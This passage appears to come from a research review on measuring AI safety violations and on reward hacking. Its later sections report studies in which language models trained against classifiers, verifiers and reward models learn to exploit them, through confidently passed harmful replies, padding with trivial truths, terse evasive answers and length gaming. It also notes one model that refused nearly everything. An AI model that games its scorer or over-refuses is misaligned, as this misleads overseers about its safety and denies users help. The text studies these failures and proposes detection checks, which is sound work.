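When $\lambda$ is small, the method nearly adds up severity, so the policies are almost tied. When $\lambda$ is large, it nearly counts the runs with violations, and policy B does much better. The signal is always graded, but each additional unit of harm adds less to the loss than the one before. If policy B's violation were a thousand times as large, so would be the average cost, but the loss at $\lambda = 0.2$ would rise only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, this measure can stay the same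 while the expected cost grows without limit.

To check how far the two measures agree, they plot a violation-depth profile, which shows how often the accumulated cost reaches each depth. For policy A, the profile is 7% up to a depth of 1 and then zero. For policy B, it is 1% up to a depth of 7. The area under each profile is the average cost, which is 0.07 for both policies, but the profiles show that A's violations are more frequent and shallower than B's.

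If the profile falls exponentially from 100%, the survival measure determines the average cost, so limiting one can substitute for limiting the other. Milosevic and colleagues found the closest match to this shape in two simulated running tasks. In a driving task with buttons, the profile didn't match it, and a version of their method with fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. They present the method as suitable for signals such as excessive joint torque, which indicate that a simulated person's gait is getting worse, not that an allowance is running out. The method doesn't guarantee that individual actions will be safe.

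### One limit for different costs

Benchmarks can blur the difference between counting and adding up by applying one limit to both. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use five kinds of constraint and limit the average cost per episode to 25 for all of them.

| Constraint | Cost at each step |
|---|---|
| Speed | pass/fail: over the limit or not |
| Contact | pass/fail: a restricted limb touches the ground or not |
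| Boundary | pass/fail: outside the permitted area or not |
| Height | graded: grows with height above the limit |
| Hazards | pass/fail for hitting solid obstacles, graded by depth for regions the robot can enter |

The limit therefore caps the number of violating steps in some tasks and their total severity in others. CRAX reports that PPO-Lagrangian stayed below 25 on 96% of the combinations of task and difficulty, compared with 71% for P3O, a method that gradually raises its penalty. P3O had the highest reward of any safe method on 8 of the 24 combinations, and PPO-Lagrangian on 2. The percentages measure how well each method keeps to a limit, but they combine limits on frequency with limits on severity. Reporting the pass/fail and graded tasks separately would show whether a method keeps to one kind of limit better than the other.

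### How the threshold changes a violation rate

Reports on language models often give a single violation rate, which depends on where the threshold for a violation is set. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Microsoft researchers Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) studied 1,250 replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Trained annotators labeled the prompts and replies on a four-level version of Microsoft's severity scale, rating 1,109 replies safe, 95 low, 39 medium and 7 high.

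| A violation starts at | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 141 | 11.28% |
| Medium | 46 | 3.68% |
| High | 7 | 0.56% |

The rate changes by a factor of 20 even though the replies are the same. Two developers could therefore publish very different rates for equally safe models, or one developer could report an improvement after changing only the policy.

Hu and colleagues also compared the severity of each reply with that of its prompt. Severity fell in 61% of the pairs, stayed the same in 36% and rose in 3%. A violation rate doesn't show this, because it treats a harmful reply to a harmless question in the same way as one that repeats the harm already in the prompt. The published figures also imply a more detailed breakdown:

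| Reply | 854 harmful prompts | 396 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 745 | 364 |
| Harmful, but less severe than the prompt | 18 | – |
| Harmful, as severe as the prompt | 83 | – |
| More severe than the prompt | 8 | 32 |

Most of the 36% of pairs with unchanged severity were safe replies to safe prompts. Only 83 pairs, or 7% of the total, had a harmful prompt and a reply of the same severity. The overall percentages therefore depend on the mix of prompts. Among harmful prompts alone, 89% of replies were less severe than the prompt.

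Of the 40 replies that raised the severity, 32 answered prompts rated safe. A filter that checked replies only after a harmful prompt would miss all 32, although 29 of those were low severity and none was high. The 7 most severe replies all followed harmful prompts.

The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity level, and the researchers turned off content filters, so the rates aren't estimates of how often the models cause harm in ordinary use. They also can't be used to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5.1, because the models answered different prompts.

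The choice of scorer can change the rate as much as the threshold does. Hu and colleagues asked two language models to grade the same replies in each of four harm categories. When GPT-5 flagged harm in a reply, people agreed only 23% of the time, and it found 48% of the harm that people had found. It therefore raised about twice as many flags as people did. DeepSeek V3.1 raised about 17% fewer flags than people but missed two thirds of the harm they had found. A total close to the human one can include many errors in both directions. Both models were much better at grading prompts, so testing them only on prompts would have overstated their reliability on replies.

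### What to publish

A useful report on violations needs four kinds of result.

1. The violation rate at a stated threshold. The report should also state the number of outputs, the source of the prompts and how often the scorer agrees with people. Giving the rate at several thresholds lets readers with a stricter or looser policy use the results. For agents and robots, the share of runs with any violation belongs next to the average cost.

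2. The number of outputs at every severity level, including safe ones. From these counts, readers can work out rates, averages and tails for themselves. Like a share of severe failures, an average over violations alone can fall because a model has produced more mild ones. *MME-Safety* averages severity only over harmful replies, but it also reports the harmful rate. Multiplying the two gives the average severity over all replies, which doesn't have this problem.

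3. The worst cases, checked by people. A high score may be a false alarm, and two outputs at the top level may differ greatly in how much damage they could do. The worst case also depends on the size of the test. A test of 50 replies has a 61% chance of missing policy B's violation entirely, which would make the policy look perfect. With 300 replies, the chance falls to 5%.

4. Refusals, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on the first three results. The quality of refusals matters too. Hu and colleagues rated how relevant each reply was to its prompt, with full marks for a refusal that explained itself and offered a safe alternative. Only 2.3% of replies got the lowest rating, which covered generic refusals and unrelated answers, while all 8 replies that made a harmful prompt's severity worse got the highest. Relevance therefore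 can't stand in for safety, and the two need separate figures.

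## How models game each signal and how to detect it

A model can also lower its measured violation rate by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues ran into a related problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), where they used Perspective API's toxicity score to "detoxify" a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed high-scoring documents from its training data, discarded outputs that a separate classifier rated toxic, and steered its choice of words away from toxicity. With all three methods together, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1%.

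People also rated the treated models' text as less toxic, so part of the improvement was real. But after the strongest treatments, they judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring texts from the model with the most heavily filtered training data. Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text about or by marginalized groups. The score was also misleading about dialect. The most heavily filtered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of prompts that were tweets in African-American English, compared with 14% for tweets in White-aligned English, although people found similarly low toxicity in both.

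Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. One steering method doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and quadrupled it on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The untreated model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and the strongest setting of another method raised that ratio to almost 400.

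Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. Annotators who didn't know the dialect often misjudged it as toxic, and identity words were common in toxic comments because many such comments attack minorities. Classifiers trained on these labels learned to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, but they included both a pass/fail signal, in filtering, which applies a cutoff to the classifier's score, and a graded one, in steering, which uses the classifier's graded output. Both methods harmed the same groups, so changing the form of the signal doesn't fix a biased classifier.

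Newer scorers still have such biases. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models are less accurate on African American Language and often score it lower. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared scores for the same content in two dialects and found that every reward model it tested scored one dialect higher on some topics and the other higher on different topics. In one family of models, the average gap went from 0.41 in favor of standard English to 0.19 in favor of the other dialect after instruction tuning. A developer therefore can't correct the bias by adding a constant to the score. The 2021 results can't be rescored after December 31, 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day.

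### What each signal rewards a model for exploiting

A pass/fail signal doesn't prevent gaming. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO training with a verifier that accepted or rejected each answer. Averaged over five runs, the share of test answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of test answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. At the start, more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong, so the experiment shows how gaming grows rather than how it begins.

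In an experiment that changed only the form of the reward, a pass/fail signal led to harmful replies that the scorer confidently rated as safe, while a graded signal led to harmful replies that just passed. This is the opposite of what the reward calculations seem to encourage. Suppose a scorer gives a harmful reply a 55% probability of being harmful. Under a pass/fail signal with a threshold of 0.5, a small change that lowers the probability to 45% earns the full reward, and lowering it further adds nothing. If the reward is one minus the probability, the same change adds only 0.10, but the policy can gain another 0.40 by lowering the probability to 5%. A pass/fail signal should therefore lead to replies that just pass, and a graded signal to harmful replies that the scorer confidently rates as safe.

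### The Jev experiment

Lee and colleagues ran that experiment with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability of a "yes" to a fixed question instead of writing text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, with eight replies to each of 32 prompts per step. About 40% of the prompts were harmful. For replies to these prompts, one version used one minus Jev's harm probability as the reward, and the other gave a reward of 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In both versions, replies to all other prompts received a graded reward that was higher the less they looked like refusals.

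Each version had two runs that differed only in their random seeds. The table shows results after the last step, except for the share of silent groups, which covers all 300 steps.

| Measure | Before training | Harm probability | Same score, cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HarmBench, a safety test | 28.7% | 4.0%, 15.3% | 16.3%, 16.7% |
| Refusals of safe prompts | 8.0% | 6.0%, 7.2% | 4.8%, 2.8% |
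| Wins against the starting model on helpfulness | 50% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Silent groups among harmful prompts | – | 75%, 70% | 92%, 92% |

One of the two graded-signal runs produced the safest model, but the other ended up barely safer than the two binary-signal runs. That second graded run had been much safer at step 200, when only 1.3% of attacks succeeded. Lee and colleagues note that checkpoints from one run often differ more than the reward conditions do at a single checkpoint, so HarmBench alone is weak evidence for either signal.

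The two forms differed more clearly in how much harm the judge missed. Lee and colleagues also scored every reply with a second model, Qwen3Guard, whose scores did not affect the reward. They counted a reply as confidently passed harm if Qwen3Guard rated it unsafe and Jev gave it a harm probability of about 7% or less. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299, for replies to harmful prompts.

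| Reward | Harmful replies | Share of those that Jev confidently passed | Confidently passed harm, out of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Cut at 0.5, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Cut at 0.5, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

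The last column is the product of the other two. In every run, Jev missed a growing share of the remaining harm. Under the graded reward, training reduced the amount of missed harm, but it reduced detected harm faster. Under the binary reward, the amount of missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, and both increases were statistically significant. The binary runs still ended with fewer successful attacks than the starting model, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would not have noticed this increase.

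Lee and colleagues say that binary rewards produce sparse but oversized signals. In the groups that weren't silent, the standard deviation was about 0.41 for binary rewards and 0.06 for graded ones. But their training divides each group's rewards by that standard deviation, which removes the difference in size.

The same division by the spread suggests another explanation, which nobody has tested. Suppose seven of eight replies are refusals with a harm probability of 0.1%, and the eighth is a harmful reply that Jev mistakenly scores at 5%. Under the binary reward, all eight pass, so the group gives no training signal. Under the graded reward, the harmful reply gets a slightly lower reward than the others, and GRPO turns that small difference into an advantage of −2.65. The graded signal can therefore push against harm that Jev misses, as long as Jev gives that harm a slightly higher probability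 than a refusal, because dividing by the spread would then amplify useful information instead of noise.

### How far the result reaches

The binary version ran on only one model, with two seeds. The closest evidence from another model comes from runs that used GPT-4o mini's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward. Confidently passed harm rose in both runs on Llama and fell in both on Qwen2.5-7B, but neither change was significant.

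The rise in missed harm under the binary reward was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs. On the other prompts, it was 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. These other prompts account for roughly two thirds of the total rise because they made up about 90% of the harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues made this split only after seeing the results. With a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, missed harm rose over all prompts combined in both runs but did not change significantly on the health prompts.

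People checked two of the graded runs and none of the binary ones. They judged only 13.3% of the suspected misses in those graded runs to be harmful, so much of the rise under the binary reward may consist of replies that people would accept. Lee and colleagues also compared only a yes-or-no reward and a continuous probability, so their results don't show how a scale with three or five levels would perform.

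A graded reward did not always prevent the problem either. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with the probability from WildGuard, an open safety classifier, Qwen3Guard rated under 1% of replies from late in training unsafe. But by gpt-oss's ratings, harmful replies that were confidently passed as safe became more common in both runs, and in one the rise was significant, from 0.95% to 2.01%. The two reference models' ratings differed mainly on replies that mixed refusal with compliance.

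The graded Jev reward also made the model less helpful. The average length of its answers to ordinary requests fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other, because the reward penalized refusals but not thin answers. When Lee and colleagues added a helpfulness score for ordinary requests, the model scored higher on helpfulness than its starting version in both runs, and only 1.7% and 3.3% of attacks succeeded. Larger models may have less need for a helpfulness score. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), training on a safety classifier's score alone made a small model refuse nearly everything but improved larger models.

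### The opposite result for factual accuracy

Chen and colleagues trained models to make fewer factual errors and found that a pass/fail reward was harder to game than a continuous one. For the pass/fail reward, their program retrieved web documents relevant to each reply, and a language model checked whether the reply contradicted them. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The continuous reward, VeriScore, splits a reply into separate claims and measures the share that the documents support. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models they trained.

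| Measure | Before training | Pass/fail | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| Helpfulness on AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |

With the pass/fail reward, the model mostly left out what it had been getting wrong. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. With the continuous reward, the model learned to add true but irrelevant statements and to replace useful details with vague statements that were almost certainly true. The smaller model, Qwen3-4B, behaved similarly, but its helpfulness score fell by only 3.3 points under the continuous reward.

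Chen and colleagues tried three other rewards to find out why the pass/fail one worked:

- They converted VeriScore to pass/fail with a threshold of 0.5. Training remained sensitive to writing style, and the model still became less helpful.
- They rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, instead of the share that they supported. The model wrote less relevant but true statements.
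- They asked the language model that checked for contradictions to rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10. The trained model exploited its preference for certain styles.

The 0-to-10 rating comes closest to a fair test of grading, because the same model judged the whole reply in both cases. But the judge's instructions also changed from looking for contradictions to rating accuracy, and Chen and colleagues show these results only in a chart.

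An invented example shows why a threshold of 0.5 didn't solve the problem.

| Reply | Share of true claims | Passes at 0.5 | Passes if any error fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 true claims, 6 false | 0.40 | no | no |
| The same, plus 4 trivial truths | 0.57 | yes | no |
| Only the 4 true claims | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| 2 vague truths | 1.00 | yes | yes |

Padding raises a reply's average, so it can also lift the reply above a threshold on that average. It doesn't help under a rule that fails any reply containing an error. But the reply in the last row passes under every rule, because none of them rewards detail. Chen and colleagues' pass/fail reward had the same weakness. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model earned the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The larger model stayed helpful in the main run with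 the weaker penalty, so the strength needed may depend on the model.

### Yes-or-no rewards in empathetic conversation

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a chatbot to be empathetic, a task with no single correct answer. They used a reward model with 72 billion parameters that scored longer replies higher, and the chatbot soon learned to write replies of the maximum length. To reduce this, they compared each reply with a fixed reference answer and set the reward to the estimated probability that the reply was better. This delayed the gaming from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Converting the probability to a yes-or-no reward delayed it further.

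Like the Jev experiment, this comparison changed only the form of the reward, but here the binary reward did better. It delayed gaming but did not prevent it. The evidence is also weak, because Zhang and colleagues show the result in one chart and do not report repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues' other experiments also show that binary rewards can fail badly. To make the chatbot sound human, they rewarded replies that a judge classified as human-written. General-purpose language models were poor judges, and the chatbot learned to write strange text that they misclassified as human-written. The researchers then trained their own judge, which was given each reply without the conversation before it, and the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that didn't fit the conversation.

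### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the apparent disagreement between the experiments arises because they measured different kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues looked for harm that the judge missed, while Chen and colleagues mainly looked for lost helpfulness. The Jev experiment also measured helpfulness, and the binary reward did about as well as the graded one. Training with the binary reward gave win rates of 27.5% and 33.9% over the starting model, compared with 22.7% and 34.1% for the graded reward. The results still conflict on whether a graded or a binary reward makes it easier for a model to exploit its scorer.

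Averaging may be part of the reason models can game some signals. VeriScore averages over claims, so a model can raise its score by padding the reply, while Jev gives one probability for the whole reply. In a partial test by Chen and colleagues, a thresholded version of VeriScore still had problems, which suggests that averaging causes problems even when the final reward is pass/fail. But the model also learned to exploit the 0-to-10 rating, which judged the whole reply, so averaging can't be the only cause. Nobody has run the same test on a harm score. A harm score averaged over sentences would probably have the same weakness, because harmless sentences would dilute a harmful one.

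Graded and pass/fail scorers also make different errors. Rounding off small differences between scores removes something a model could exploit if those differences are mostly noise, but loses information if they are meaningful. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good replies. Its method scores each reply several times with random parts of the network switched off to estimate how uncertain the score is, then groups scores into levels. Training on these levels led to less gaming and better models than training on the original scores. This supports rounding off noise, but not necessarily reducing a score to two values.

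Jev may be closer to the second case, since it is well calibrated and small differences in its scores may be meaningful. Lee and colleagues' results with WildGuard show that the choice of scorer matters even when the form of the reward is the same. Scorer errors might explain the conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, but this is conjecture because no experiment has used both kinds of scorer on the same task.

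Another possible explanation is how often outputs fail. In the Jev experiment, 10% to 20% of replies to harmful prompts were harmful early in training, so most groups under the binary reward contained only passes and gave no training signal. In the factual task, more than 60% of claims in long answers were wrong at the start, which may have left more groups with a mix of passes and failures. Chen and colleagues don't report how many groups gave no signal, so this is also conjecture. The Qwen runs with yes-or-no verdicts are weak evidence against it, because about 85% of their groups gave no signal, yet confidently passed harm did not rise.

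The penalty for drifting from the starting model could also matter. Chen and colleagues found that a weak penalty let their model game a binary reward. Lee and colleagues used only a weak penalty with the binary reward, but tried one ten times as strong with the graded reward. Running the same test with the binary reward would show whether the rise in missed harm depends on the penalty's strength.

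### Checks before and during training

A scorer that does well on a fixed test can still be easy to game. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a judge that ignored the conversation was 90.8% accurate on ordinary test items and 90.6% on difficult ones. A judge that took the conversation into account scored 89.5% and 31.3%, but only this judge worked in training. Developers therefore need to check the scorer before and during training. The order of checks below is based on Lee and colleagues' validation protocol.

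1. **Find out which way the scorer errs.** This needs human-labeled replies and a confidence threshold fixed in advance. Lee and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts were correct on 100 examples, which was 0.93. On another set of 267 harmful replies, Jev confidently passed 30, or 11.2%, while it never confidently flagged a harmless reply. A scorer that errs mostly by missing harm gives the model something to exploit, whereas one that errs mostly by raising false alarms is more likely to cause over-refusal.

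2. **Have two other scorers rate the training replies.** Their ratings must not affect the reward, or the model could learn to game them too. One is not enough, because scorers tend to share blind spots. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, although about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. In the WildGuard runs, only one of the two reference models detected the rise in missed harm.

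3. **Track both the share and the amount of missed harm.** The share is the fraction of harmful replies that the training scorer confidently passes, and the amount is the number of such replies divided by all replies to harmful prompts. The share alone can be misleading, because it also rises when training removes only the harm that the scorer sees. Lee and colleagues compare the amount early and late in training. If the whole confidence interval for the change is below zero, the run passes, and if it is above zero, the developer needs another scorer or another form of reward. If the interval includes zero, or the second reference model finds a significant rise, people should check the replies. The rule concerns only the change, so a run with a lot of missed harm can pass if the amount is falling.

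4. **Have people check a sample of late replies.** The sample should include replies that all the scorers call safe. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 replies. Of 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, 13.3% were harmful according to the final label. Of the replies that both models called safe, about 0.1% were harmful, after weighting the sample to match the training data. The annotators often disagreed with each other (kappa was 0.21), and they never both labeled the same confidently passed reply as harmful, so these misses may lie close to the line between safe and harmful.

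Lee and colleagues set only the rule for the confidence threshold before their study. They based the other criteria on the study's results, so the protocol still needs to be tested on new scorers and models.

A stronger language model can't replace the human check. Of the 10 confidently passed replies that were harmful according to the final labels, GPT-4o mini caught none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one each. Developers often save money by sending only a scorer's uncertain cases to a stronger judge, but the judge then never receives the harmful replies that the scorer confidently passes. Raising Jev's confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.99 would reduce these misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful replies, but would send 63% of all replies to the stronger judge.

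Developers can also estimate before training whether the model is likely to find a known weakness. It has to produce the relevant kind of reply by chance, and the scorer has to pass it, before training can reinforce it. The expected number of such replies per step is therefore

$$E = n \cdot q \cdot f$$

where $n$ is the number of replies per step, $q$ is how often the model produces that kind of reply, and $f$ is how often the scorer wrongly passes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies this idea to judges of math answers, using exactly the same settings in the test as in training. One judge passed a certain kind of empty answer on 1.5% of problems. The model wrote such answers at most 4.4% of the time, which gave fewer than 0.17 rewarded cases per step, or about 50 over 300 steps. The model in another experiment exploited a specially built judge when the total was around 300. The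 estimate covers only weaknesses that the developer already knows about, and $q$ can grow during training.

Finding unknown weaknesses requires reading what the model writes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model that regularly checks replies from training for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. It writes a penalty for each habit, and a judge applies the penalties to every later reply. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. Some of the habits spread to most replies and even to the model's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and led to better results.

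Developers also need to repeat the checks when the scorer changes, and a commercial scorer can change without their involvement. After an update to Jev, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their test items for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on more than 98% of verdicts in every dataset, and the new one missed 29 harmful replies with high confidence, compared with 30 for the old one. For a small update like this, the protocol keeps the old confidence threshold if it still meets the accuracy rule, but repeats the check during training. A new scorer has to go through every check.
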